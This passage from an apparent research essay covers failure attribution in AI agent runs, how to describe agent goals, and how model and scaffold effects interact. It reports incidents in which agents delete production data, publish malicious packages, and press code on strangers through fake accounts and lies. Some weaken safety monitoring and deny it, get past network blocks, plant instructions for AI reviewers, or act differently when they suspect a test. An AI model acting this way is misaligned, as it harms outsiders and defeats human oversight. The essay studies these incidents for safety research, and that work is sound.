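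In one failed run of 44 steps, the agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. Nine of the 13 diagnosing models proposed a different email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in four or five of five attempts, compared with one in five with its original email. Two other models changed step 34 so that the agent looked up a particular order, and it succeeded in three of five attempts, compared with none without the change. A third model also changed step 34 but had the agent look up a different order, and the agent succeeded only once. Five attempts are few, but the run seems to have had at least two steps where a correction could lead to success, and success depended on the new action as well as on the step.

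Across 62 failed runs, two models chose the same step 62% of the time. Corrections at the step that most of the other models chose raised the success rate by 48.1 percentage points, and corrections elsewhere raised it by 30.5. Intervening at the popular step therefore worked better on average, but intervening at other steps also helped.

Human annotators disagree as well. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from Who&When and considered the label uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents tried several plans in one run (four in one case), each with its own possible point of failure. In five, two agents contributed to the error, for example when one gave an impossible instruction and the other clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the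 clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones, so its low accuracy is probably due in part to the labels.

A later recovery can also change which step counts as the critical failure. In one Who&When run, the label places the failure at step 3, where a web-browsing agent couldn't open some documents. Barke and colleagues point out that the directing agent got past this by handing the work to a file-reading agent. They put the critical failure at step 33, where that agent tried to open a file that didn't exist.

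The two definitions can give different answers for the shop's run too. Under the AgentRx definition, entry 4 is the critical failure, because the agent could have stopped at any time before it with nothing lost. Under the Who&When definition, it is probably entry 3, where the agent could have asked the engineer for access instead of searching for a token. If the agent had then noticed the name shop-live in the result and restored the orders from a backup, entry 4 would no longer be a critical failure, although the command and its immediate effect would be the same.

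Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to attribution from transcripts in general. They argue that a reader of a finished transcript can't tell a cause of the failure from something that merely accompanied it. They want researchers to restore a saved state, change only the supposed cause, and run the agent again.

Such replays also need checking. In a test without any model, Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states and confirmed by checksum that the copies were identical. When tools failed at random 5% of the time, the restored run diverged from the original in nine of the 24 cases, and at a 20% failure rate it diverged in 20. The saved states had left out the position of the random number generator, and once the researchers restored that too, all 24 runs matched. The final grade was the same throughout,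 so it is unclear how much such differences matter in practice. Replaying a real incident is harder because the shop could repeat its run only if it had a copy of the database from before 14:03:20.

### Reasons to name one step anyway

Defenders of step attribution can treat the choice of a single step as a convention. *ReCast* (2026) defines the earliest decisive error as the unique target and adds that the other steps aren't necessarily free of error. On this view it doesn't matter that several corrections would have worked, because the rule selects one of them.

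Others give a reason for the selection. When several repairs seem possible, the method in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) selects the step that introduced an error over later steps that carried it forward or exposed it. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) gives its judge similar instructions, including one to choose the earliest of several similar candidates. This makes sense for a developer because fixing the original error may also prevent the later ones.

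*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) makes the stronger claim that only one early decision introduces the error that causes the failure, but acknowledges that labels for individual steps are often ambiguous. The claim may hold for many runs, but it doesn't fit the runs with several plans or the back-office case. Researchers can guarantee a single origin by planting the error themselves. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the successor benchmark Who&When Pro has 12,326 labels from runs with one planted error. A method that finds planted errors may still do worse on failures that built up gradually.

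Attribution can also be useful across many runs even when it is unreliable for individual runs. Zhang and colleagues found that, on the runs of one system in Who&When, all three automated methods correctly identified the agent that most often made the decisive error, even though they usually got the step wrong. This is enough for a developer deciding which agent to improve first, but it doesn't help someone who has to explain a particular incident.

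The approach in *CausalFlow* (2026) is probably better for that purpose. It counts a step as responsible if at least one of the replacements it tries turns the failure into a success, so several steps can qualify. An incident report on the shop could likewise list entries 3 and 4 and explain what the agent could have done differently at each. If the report named only entry 3, readers might mistake the convention of naming the earliest error for a finding about who or what was to blame. Even the longer list covers only steps in the run, so it leaves out the engineer's decision to switch off the approval prompts.

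## Describing the agent's goals

The shop can keep its agent from repeating the deletion by moving the production token out of deploy.env. It also wants to know what the agent will do next month, in another folder, when some other system refuses it access. A list of calls or mistaken steps won't help much, because the same ones probably won't recur. The agent's goal might carry over to the new situation, which is the main argument for making the goal the unit of analysis.

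Two incidents involving Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 illustrate the argument. Both happened in capture-the-flag exercises, security tests in which an agent must retrieve hidden data, the flag, from a simulated network. In one, the agent published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. In the other, which the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran in July 2026, the agent submitted malicious code to a stranger's project on GitHub and used fake accounts to press its owner to accept it. A rule against uploading packages to PyPI would not have protected the GitHub project, but an investigator who had described the PyPI upload as an attempt to finish the exercise in a way that could harm strangers would at least have known to test for other such attempts.

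Goals can also distinguish agents that have done no damage. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never did. But when GPT-5.5 did not attack, its visible reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, while Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 therefore seems more likely to attack if the obstacles are removed.

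### METR's catalogue and its questions for investigators

METR, a nonprofit that tests how much AI agents can do on their own, keeps a public catalogue of incidents in which agents acted clearly against their users' intentions. The catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, listed 44 incidents in mid-2026 and scores each one for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond the scope and boundaries that the user intended, for instance by breaking out of a sandbox (METR, 2026). Deception covers the steps the agent took to avoid detection or conceal evidence, such as lying to the user.

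Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within the bounds of the task. In higher tiers it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the top tier it resists people investigating it or trying to shut it down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranks the incidents within each tier. Of the 44 incidents, 25 involve both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that might have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents.

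*Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the newsletter secureainow, describes an agent that accidentally saw the correct answer to a problem, then widened its confidence interval so that its result wouldn't look "implausibly tight". A log of the agent's calls would contain only the wider interval, which an honest statistician might also have chosen. The choice counts as an incident because of the agent's reason for making it.

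The catalogue can't be used to estimate how common such behavior is. METR took 18 incidents from its own evaluations, where it had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept the most interesting. Another 21 come from the reports that Anthropic publishes with its models, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that shared them anonymously, so companies that disclose more account for more of the list. The scores also don't describe an agent's goal, and according to secureainow, METR does not conclude that these agents have coherent long-term goals. But applying the word "knowingly" still requires a judgment about what the agent knew. The shop's agent would score low on overreach if it confused two databases, and higher if it knew that the token opened the live one.

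In July 2026, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of serious incidents after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to ask what "motives" drove the behavior and how training and deployment produced them. It also wants them to establish whether the agent tried to deceive people, whether several copies of a model colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances. Other questions are whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for its results, strengthened the behavior, and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. To answer these questions, METR wants independent researchers to be able to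 run the models, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. It admits that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

A log can't show what an agent would have done in other circumstances. To find that out, someone has to run the model again, as both Anthropic and AISI did that autumn.

### Anthropic's assessment of four intrusions

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which its models had broken into outsiders' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left access open. Anthropic studied three of the incidents in depth and considered the PyPI upload the most worrying.

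In that run, the agent had read that someone at the fictional target company would periodically install a certain Python package, and that nobody had registered the name on PyPI. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name. It spent most of the session trying to get a PyPI account, which involved trying many email providers, looking for a phone number, and searching for cryptocurrency to pay for one. After it published the package, 15 outside machines installed it. One of them leaked its credentials, which the agent used to enter a security company's live database. In its visible reasoning, the agent generally called all of this a simulation.

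When Anthropic first disclosed the incident in July, it accepted that explanation. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) accordingly described Mythos 5 as "believing it was part of a simulation". In September, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims about the model's beliefs when the only evidence was the model's own statements about them.

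The new assessment therefore combined four methods. The researchers read the visible reasoning. They cut off the transcript at chosen points and asked the model about its situation. They used interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into words. They also resampled, replaying the run many times from an edited transcript to see how often the model took the same harmful action.

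To test whether the model could tell that the internet was real, researchers showed each tool result from the run to a fresh copy of Mythos 5 with no other context. The copies judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly described the results this way in its reasoning for only 1% of its actions, and had described them as part of the simulation for 72%. When questioned shortly after settling on the PyPI plan, it acknowledged in up to 88% of its answers that its actions might affect real systems. By the time it published the package, it acknowledged this in almost none. It admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the researchers described a question as private, compared with 13% otherwise.

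Resampling showed how little these admissions affected what the model did. When the model was about to commit to the plan, the researchers added evidence that the internet was real. The share of continuations in which the model wrote that this might be so rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went on acting outside the sandbox in about 45% of continuations with or without the evidence. A single line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet ended every attempt to upload the package by the original route, although in 22% of continuations the model then looked for a simulated way to upload it. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect".

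The interpretability results were weaker. In 44 of the 234 actions where the agent called the environment simulated in its reasoning, one tool produced a description suggesting that the environment was real. Anthropic warns that this tool can invent things and treats the result as inconclusive.

The other two models behaved differently. An unreleased research model lost its target when the machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. It tested whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and broke into neighboring systems, which belonged to outsiders. It stopped when it recognized the name of a real company. That is weak evidence of a scruple, because when the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Opus 4.7 recognized early that its target was a real company, but assumed that the company was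 part of the exercise because it shared a name with the fictional target and the exercise network could reach it. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack.

Anthropic concluded that the models had shown biased reasoning, which favored whatever justified continuing, and recklessness, a willingness to keep trying even when this could cause harm. It rated the three incidents differently on each point and found no evidence of any goal beyond the assigned task. METR's question about training remains largely open, as Anthropic found no single root cause. Biased reasoning appeared in training runs but didn't become more frequent as training went on. Adding more alignment training reduced it on a separate test, which may explain why newer models show less of it. METR has since agreed to investigate the incidents independently.

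### Two studies of the AISI test

AISI's July test differed because AISI left internet access open on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to find out what they can do. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in nine of 43 runs Mythos 5 went beyond the evaluation's scope in ways that affected real people and organizations.

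XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the worst run. After trying the permitted methods and failing, the agent concluded that its target got software from GitHub and chose a project there without properly checking that it was connected to the target. After the agent submitted the malicious code, an outside developer warned that the code was harmful. The agent called the problem an "honest mistake", pretended to fix the code, and tried to add the malicious part again. It continued until it reached its limit on text. The owner never accepted the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. In six of the other eight runs, the agent repeatedly guessed at the password of the evaluation computer, and in five it tried to plant instructions for AI systems that might review its code.

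Anthropic and AISI published separate studies of the test on the same day in October. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic rated the case about as serious as the PyPI upload but somewhat less of a departure from the task, because the agent had begun with permitted methods. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty". That judgment depends partly on whether the model thought the owner was a real person. Lying to a character in an exercise is closer to bluffing in a game, and Mythos 5 had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas".

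AISI's scaffold, like Codex, condenses long runs into a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed misleading words such as "persona". They then added up to 16 statements indicating that the owner was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the internet was real. Finally, they either let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator answering its tool calls, or asked it directly about the owner.

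After about four of these additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack, or preparations for it, in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25. Most of the other models also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would do real harm, though Opus 5.5 never attacked.

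The researchers then looked at the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the owner wasn't real. In 90% of its answers, it mentioned that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but such a file is just as likely if the owner is a real programmer who uses one. It also argued that an exercise must have a solution, so the owner must be part of it. The researchers counted 15 kinds of invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the owner was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the motivation was probably to complete the assigned task, but acknowledge that this is difficult to analyze.

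AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they compared and that its reasoning leaned toward whatever let it continue, but they disagree about why newer models do better. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved alignment training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the newer models held back because they recognized a test. Mythos 5 wrote that it might be in a test in only 2% of its runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. The size of the improvement also depends on the test. In the replication that Anthropic built for its September assessment, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5.

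Anthropic's and AISI's experiments also appear to conflict over what stops Mythos 5, since one plain statement was enough in Anthropic's and 16 were not enough in AISI's. Timing probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic's statement came immediately before the model's next action, while AISI's additions were in a summary that was further back with every turn. Anthropic's own scope reminder had lost more than half its effect after three turns.

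### Several goals can fit the same acts

Even with all this evidence, it's hard to say what Mythos 5 was trying to do. It may have wanted to finish the exercise no matter who got hurt. It may have been trying to win what it thought was a game, and not have been willing to harm real people. Or it may have had no real goal and simply continued what it had started, because a long record of attacking makes another attack the most likely next step. The momentum effect supports this last explanation. The search through email providers, phone numbers and cryptocurrency counts against it, since momentum alone would be unlikely to produce so many different means to one end.

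Flawed instructions make an agent's goals harder to describe. In ten of AISI's runs with Mythos 5, the instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the solution off limits, and in seven of those the agent tried to attack it anyway. An investigator could interpret this as contempt for the rules or as a correct guess that the rules contained a mistake.

OpenAI ran into the same difficulty with two cases it described in October 2026. Its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied doing so. An agent that wanted to escape oversight might behave like this. OpenAI thought the behavior could also be benign over-persistence, meaning that the agents removed an obstacle to their work without having any goal about the monitoring itself, but said it had no satisfying explanation. The false denial is some evidence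 against the benign reading but doesn't rule it out, because a model can also misreport its actions by mistake.

Reading the agent's reasoning or questioning the agent doesn't reliably settle such cases. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that both kinds of evidence come from the model under investigation and that it's unclear how to verify them. The answers also change with the wording. When the researchers asked whether the owner was real, instead of whether an attack would harm a real person, the clear gap between words and actions remained in three models and mostly disappeared in the others. Anthropic confronted Mythos 5 with its own admissions that its actions might do harm and asked why it was continuing. In 56% of cases the model took the admission back, and in 7% it stopped or did less. Its acknowledgments of possible harm had fallen to almost nothing, but they jumped to about 40%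 after the scaffold condensed the record for the second time. Because the agent's stated beliefs can change when its record is summarized, they are a poor guide to what it will do next.

### What words like "scheming" claim

Readers tend to take a word such as "motive" or "scheming" to mean more than the evidence supports. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield and colleagues (2025) compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach language to apes. They argued that the ape researchers had attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes, and lacked a clear theory of what they were looking for. AI researchers, they argued, risked repeating these mistakes. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* similarly complains that people apply "misalignment" to ordinary errors as well as to deliberate attempts to overcome oversight.

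What a count of incidents means can depend heavily on how an incident is defined. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) identified 698 incidents in a search of more than 183,420 transcripts that people had posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. It defines scheming as the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, but its count also includes "scheming-related" behavior, which may be a single action against the user's wishes, with nothing hidden. The total is therefore not a count of secret plans. The shop's deletion could qualify based on entry 4 alone, whichever explanation of it is right.

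The study partly answers the kind of criticism Summerfield and colleagues made. Experimenters may set up artificial situations that push a model toward bad behavior, whereas these incidents came from ordinary use. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold, so growing interest in the subject probably doesn't explain the whole increase. However, people choose what to post, and a screenshot may leave out the instruction that would explain the agent's action.

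A description can go further and leave out the agent's own goals altogether. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* argues that agents can cause damage without an independent agenda if they have a broad enough goal, ambiguous rules and access to the real world. The three assessments fit this view well, since none found evidence that Mythos 5 wanted anything except to solve the exercise. But an investigator still has to explain why Opus 4.7 responded to clues about authorization while Mythos 5 largely ignored evidence that its surroundings were real. Their instructions can't explain this difference, because both were told to find a flag. The explanation might be how much each model lets the task outweigh everything else, which is a modest claim about goals.

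The modest version also answers much of the worry about mental vocabulary. A report can say that an agent had a goal and mean only that its behavior still tends toward a certain outcome when circumstances change. Anyone with access to the model can test this prediction, whether or not the model has anything like a human wish. In similar advice to evaluators from AISI, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as a simulation in its reasoning. They note that OpenAI found models suspecting a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

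### Telling a goal from a misread instruction

If an agent has misread an instruction, correcting the mistake should change what it does, but an agent that puts the outcome first will probably carry on or look for another way to reach it. To distinguish the two, investigators can replay the run, as Canale and Soulis did, with the supposed mistake corrected before the harmful act, and compare the results with uncorrected replays. The research model that stopped when it saw a real company's name would have seemed careful if Anthropic had looked only at the original run.

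Researchers should try placing the correction both just before the act and much earlier. If it works only when it's the last thing the agent has read, the agent has understood it, and misreading is no longer a good explanation. The cause could still be a goal or a habit. Researchers can test which by blocking the agent's route, since an agent that keeps finding new ways to the same outcome is doing more than repeating itself. They can also give the agent the option to stop. Anthropic told the research model that it could end a broken task without penalty, and in the replays it did so every time within four turns of discovering that its target was gone. A model whose goal was to break into other people's systems would have had no reason to take that option.

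By this test, Opus 4.7 comes closest to having misread its instructions, because it attacked much less once it had reason to think that the attack was unauthorized. Mythos 5 is harder to classify. A plain statement ended its uploads to PyPI, but it sometimes then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. The research model likewise attacked no real targets when it saw only clear evidence that the internet was real, and then always looked for simulated ones. The goal that best fits these results is probably the one the operator assigned, which was to solve the exercise. Both models also seem to have been somewhat reluctant to attack real people, but in Mythos 5 this reluctance rarely had any effect unless the reminder was explicit and recent.

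Even when researchers carry it out well, the test shows how often an agent does something, which can't prove why it acted as it did in the original run. A model may also notice that it's being tested. AISI left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of its main replay results for this reason. In the 100 simulated exercises, that model wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated.

The shop could try a small version with a harmless copy of its database. Just before entry 4, the investigators would add a line saying that PROD_DB_TOKEN opens the customers' database and that the test orders are elsewhere. If the agent usually left the customers' orders alone and reported that it had no access, the report could reasonably call the deletion a misunderstanding. If it usually deleted them anyway, or searched for a third credential, the report could say that this agent tends to put finishing the task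 ahead of the limits on it, and say how often it did so. The investigators would find it harder to let the agent stop and ask without changing what they were testing, because the scaffold's standing instructions had forbidden it.

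## Describing the model together with its scaffold

Suppose the shop runs its replays and the agent usually deletes the customers' orders anyway. The shop would then know what this agent tends to do, but not whether to replace the model or the scaffold, because every replay used the same scaffold.

A statement about the model alone needs further evidence because a model never acts alone. In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) write the agent loop as a formula in which the scaffold consists of three procedures. At each step, the first procedure builds the model's input from the state of the run. The model then chooses an action with probabilities that depend only on that input. The second procedure carries out the action and returns an observation and a new state, and the third determines whether the run stops.

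c_t = C(s_t),  a_t ~ π_m(· | c_t),  (o_t, s_{t+1}) ~ U(s_t, a_t)

The model produces only the middle step of the loop, the response. A different scaffold may give the model a different input, or turn the same response into a different event. A benchmark scores the result of the whole loop, so the score describes the model and scaffold together.

The choice of scaffold can matter more than the choice among leading models. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of long programming tasks. Six leading models scored within 4.9 percentage points of one another in the same standard scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points, from 45.9% to 55.4%, when it moved from that scaffold to Claude Code.

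### Two models and two scaffolds

An invented example shows why nobody can simply subtract the scaffold's contribution. Two models take the same test in two scaffolds.

| | Scaffold X | Scaffold Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 |
| Model B | 50 | 45 |

Model B leads by 10 points in X, and model A leads by 15 in Y. A company that tests in only X or only Y will buy the model that leads there.

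A's 60 points in Y can't be split into a fixed share from the model and a fixed share from the scaffold, because the effect of changing the model depends on the scaffold. Statisticians call this an interaction. Replacing A with B lowers the score by 15 points, and replacing Y with X lowers it by 20. If these effects simply added up, replacing both would lower the score by 35. It falls by only 10, because B scores 50 in X.

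Wang and colleagues split each score y into an overall average μ, a model effect α, a scaffold effect β, an interaction γ and the variation ε between repeated runs:

y = μ + α_m + β_h + γ_mh + ε

Here the average is 48.75. The model effects are ±1.25, the scaffold effects ±3.75 and the interaction ±6.25. Each one's share of the variation is proportional to its square, which gives about 3% for the model, 26% for the scaffold and 71% for the interaction. If we replace Y with a scaffold Z, in which A scores 45 and B scores 55, B leads by 10 in both scaffolds and the interaction disappears. The model's share rises to 80%, although neither model has changed, because that share depends on which scaffolds are compared.

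Published estimates of how much variation comes from the model and how much from the scaffold differ widely for the same reason. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 programming tasks and found that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. Wang and colleagues ran five models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each, for a total of 8,025 runs. They attributed 58% of the variation to the model, 12% to the scaffold, 12% to the interaction between the two and 18% to differences between repeated runs.

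These findings are compatible because the studies compared different models and scaffolds. Zhang and colleagues chose models with nearly equal scores on a public leaderboard and made one scaffold deliberately bare, without retries or any way to condense a long history. Wang and colleagues used finished products, such as Codex and Claude Code, and models of quite different sizes. Even within their study, the result depended on which models were included. In finding facts in long patient histories, the model mattered more than the scaffold across all five models, but the scaffold mattered more across their three main models.

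Small samples can also make an interaction look stronger than it is. Zhang and colleagues compared each pair of models in each pair of scaffolds, and the higher-scoring model changed with the scaffold in six of nine comparisons. Three of those changes depend on a lead of half a percentage point, or one attempt out of 200.

### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested the prediction that better models need less help from a scaffold, which was registered publicly before data collection. The study tested five models on 139 questions from the GAIA benchmark, with three attempts per question, and compared three scaffolds. In ReAct, the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In Planner-Actor-Rater, the same model plans, acts and reviews in turn. The third scaffold makes the model write a full plan before it can use any tools.

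The scaffold's effect differed from model to model, but it was smaller for stronger models, as predicted, only on the easier questions. On those, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was 25 points for Haiku, the weakest of the three Claude models, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points. Opus 4.7 scored 56% on the harder questions in ReAct and 84% in Planner-Actor-Rater.

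These figures exclude attempts that hit a software fault affecting only the Claude models. If those attempts count as failures, the 28-point gap falls to 14. Excluding them may make the two structured scaffolds look better than they are, since the fault seems to have occurred in longer runs, which were probably harder. ReAct also had slightly different tools. The study is therefore good evidence that a stronger model can still depend heavily on its scaffold, but weaker evidence that the dependence grows.

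The same problems affect a reversal like the one in the invented example. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro beat Opus 69% to 56% in ReAct, but Opus beat Gemini 84% to 75% in Planner-Actor-Rater. If the faulty attempts are counted as failures, Gemini leads in both scaffolds. The comparison between the two structured scaffolds is more convincing because they had identical tools. With every attempt counted, the move from Planner-Actor-Rater to the plan-first scaffold raised Gemini from 75% to 86% and cut Haiku from 43% to about 23%.

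### Putting every benchmark in one scaffold

In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept the scaffold fixed by moving seven benchmarks into one shared scaffold, while preserving the tasks and the rules for success. They ran 15 models for more than 400,000 attempts and compared the scores with those reported from the benchmarks' own scaffolds.

Some scores rose with the shared scaffold. GPT-3.5 Turbo went from 36.7% to 63.3% on a set of database tasks, apparently because the original parser, which extracts commands from text, had often failed to read the model's output. Other scores fell when the shared scaffold replaced one specialized for the benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 35.5 points on the retail tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service test. On the retail tasks of the older τ-bench, GPT-4o led GPT-3.5 Turbo by 61.2% to 20.0% in the original scaffold but trailed it by 28.7% to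 55.7% in the shared one.

In one task, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the current head of the school that a football coach once attended. It had the same search tools in both scaffolds and began with the same three searches. In the original scaffold, it then answered "I do not know", the wording suggested in its instructions for such cases, with 17 of its 20 steps unused. In the shared scaffold, it kept searching and found the name. An investigator who had only the transcript from the original scaffold could correctly locate the failed step and still wrongly conclude that the model lacked the ability to find the name.

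It's fair to say that the parser distorted the database scores, since the test was meant to measure skill with databases. The drops are harder to interpret, because a specialized scaffold may have inflated the original scores or the shared one may have held the models back. Zhu and colleagues claim only that their scaffold is the same for every model and open to inspection, not that it is neutral. Many of the models are several generations old, so the effects may be larger or smaller for current ones.

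### Sorting errors by their source

Logs may help separate the model's errors from the scaffold's. *Execution Trace Analysis for Understanding AI Agent Behavior* (2026), a senior thesis at Princeton, sorts errors into those from the model, those from the scaffold, those from the infrastructure and those that follow from earlier errors. Its experiments used SciCode, a set of scientific programming tasks, and varied the scaffold, the model's settings and its reasoning mode. More complex scaffolds raised costs through excessive planning, extra steps and a growing history, and lowered accuracy even with a strong model. More reasoning effort could also hurt in a badly designed scaffold.

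This sorting helps a developer decide what to repair first, but a failure caused by the interaction between model and scaffold doesn't fit neatly into one category. Wang and colleagues built a small scaffold that let them switch off one feature at a time. In one version, models had to search for a tool and then run it through a general command. The models found the right tool but called it by its own name instead of using the general command, so the scaffold rejected the call. With Qwen3.6, this happened in 95 of 96 runs on clinical calculations, and the runs used three times as much text for the same score.

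One could call this a model error, because the model used the wrong command, or a scaffold error, because Claude Code lets a model call a tool by name once the model has found it. Changing either the model or the scaffold would solve the problem. Similarly, in the shop, the model looked for another credential after a refusal, and the scaffold passed that refusal on like any other result. A report that assigns the error to the model or the scaffold should state the alternative used for comparison, such as another model in the same scaffold.

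### Unsafe behavior after ordinary errors

The scaffold also affects what an agent does when something goes wrong. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple tasks, such as summarizing a file or analyzing a dataset from the web. They simulated seven ordinary errors, including a missing file, a refused permission and a web page that didn't exist, without trying to trick the agents. They call unsafe behavior in response to such an error an "accidental meltdown", a term that would also describe the shop's case.

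Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297 (65%) included at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity. The agents told the user about only half of these behaviors. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same grading found one unsafe behavior of medium severity and none of high severity. A model did the grading, and in a check on 260 behaviors it agreed with experts on the type of behavior 96.5% of the time.

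In an early trial, an agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website, then downloaded every text file from the researcher's public code. One of them contained safety-test questions about biological weapons. OpenAI blocked the account, and the matter eventually reached campus security.

Meltdowns occurred with every combination of model and scaffold, but they took different forms. The table shows the number of GPT-5's unsafe behaviors after it encountered a missing web page, across 120 runs with each scaffold.

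| Behavior | Claw Code | Codex | HAL Generalist Agent | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing the web beyond the task | 0 | 18 | 83 | 49 |
| Contacting third parties | 0 | 40 | 65 | 8 |
| False or unsupported claims | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| Weakening the security of connections | 37 | 3 | 4 | 26 |

Runs with the other three scaffolds give almost no evidence that GPT-5 tends to make false claims when a page is missing, though someone who had seen only the Codex runs might report that it does. The table can't show which scaffold feature made the difference, because the scaffolds differ in many ways.

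In one run from a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, the agent discovered that a network block was preventing its download, so it stopped and wrote this down. The scaffold, Claude Code, was in a mode that keeps an agent working until it reaches a set goal, and it prompted the model to continue. The agent then got around the block and saved the method in its memory, where later agents could find it. Its final answer mentioned the bypass but not the saved instructions. If Claude Code had let the run end when the agent first stopped, the run would have been an example of caution.

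A scaffold can also hide unsafe behavior. When Zhu and colleagues moved a safety benchmark into their shared scaffold, the share of safe interactions fell by about 10 points for Llama 3.1 70B, to 21.0%, and by about 14 points for Qwen2.5 72B, to 22.9%. They suggest the share fell because more of the models' commands ran in the new scaffold. Some of the earlier "safe" results may have been harmful attempts that failed because of their format.

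### Tendencies that persist across scaffolds

It is still reasonable to attribute a tendency to the model if it persists when the scaffold changes, and several results support doing so. Jha and colleagues found meltdowns in every scaffold, and five of their 13 types of unsafe behavior became steadily more common in more capable GPT models. AISI and Anthropic built separate tests, and both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model they compared.

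Wang and colleagues offer another reason to credit the model. On two kinds of medical task, they compared scaffolds on how often they led to an answer and how good the answers were. Answer rates differed between scaffolds by up to 54 points. On questions answered in every scaffold, scores differed by only 2 to 6 points in eight of ten comparisons. Whether an answer is produced may therefore depend mostly on the scaffold, and its quality mostly on the model. But the questions answered in every scaffold are probably easier, so this may not hold for the others.

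How consistently a tendency appears across scaffolds depends on how broadly one describes it. GPT-5 often does something unsafe after an error in all four scaffolds, but it often makes false claims after an error in only one.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) comes closest to the right test. Six models answered the same safety questions directly and in three scaffolds, which produced 60,112 scored answers. Gringras preregistered that a difference within two percentage points would count as practically no difference. A small study can miss an effect, so to show that two conditions are equivalent, the data must rule out any difference larger than this margin.

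Two of the scaffolds passed, a ReAct loop and one that adds a second, critical reviewer. Each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 points. The third, called map-reduce, splits a question into parts, has the model work on each part separately, and combines the results. It lowered the share by 7.3 points. Much of that drop probably occurred because the separate parts usually left out the multiple-choice options.

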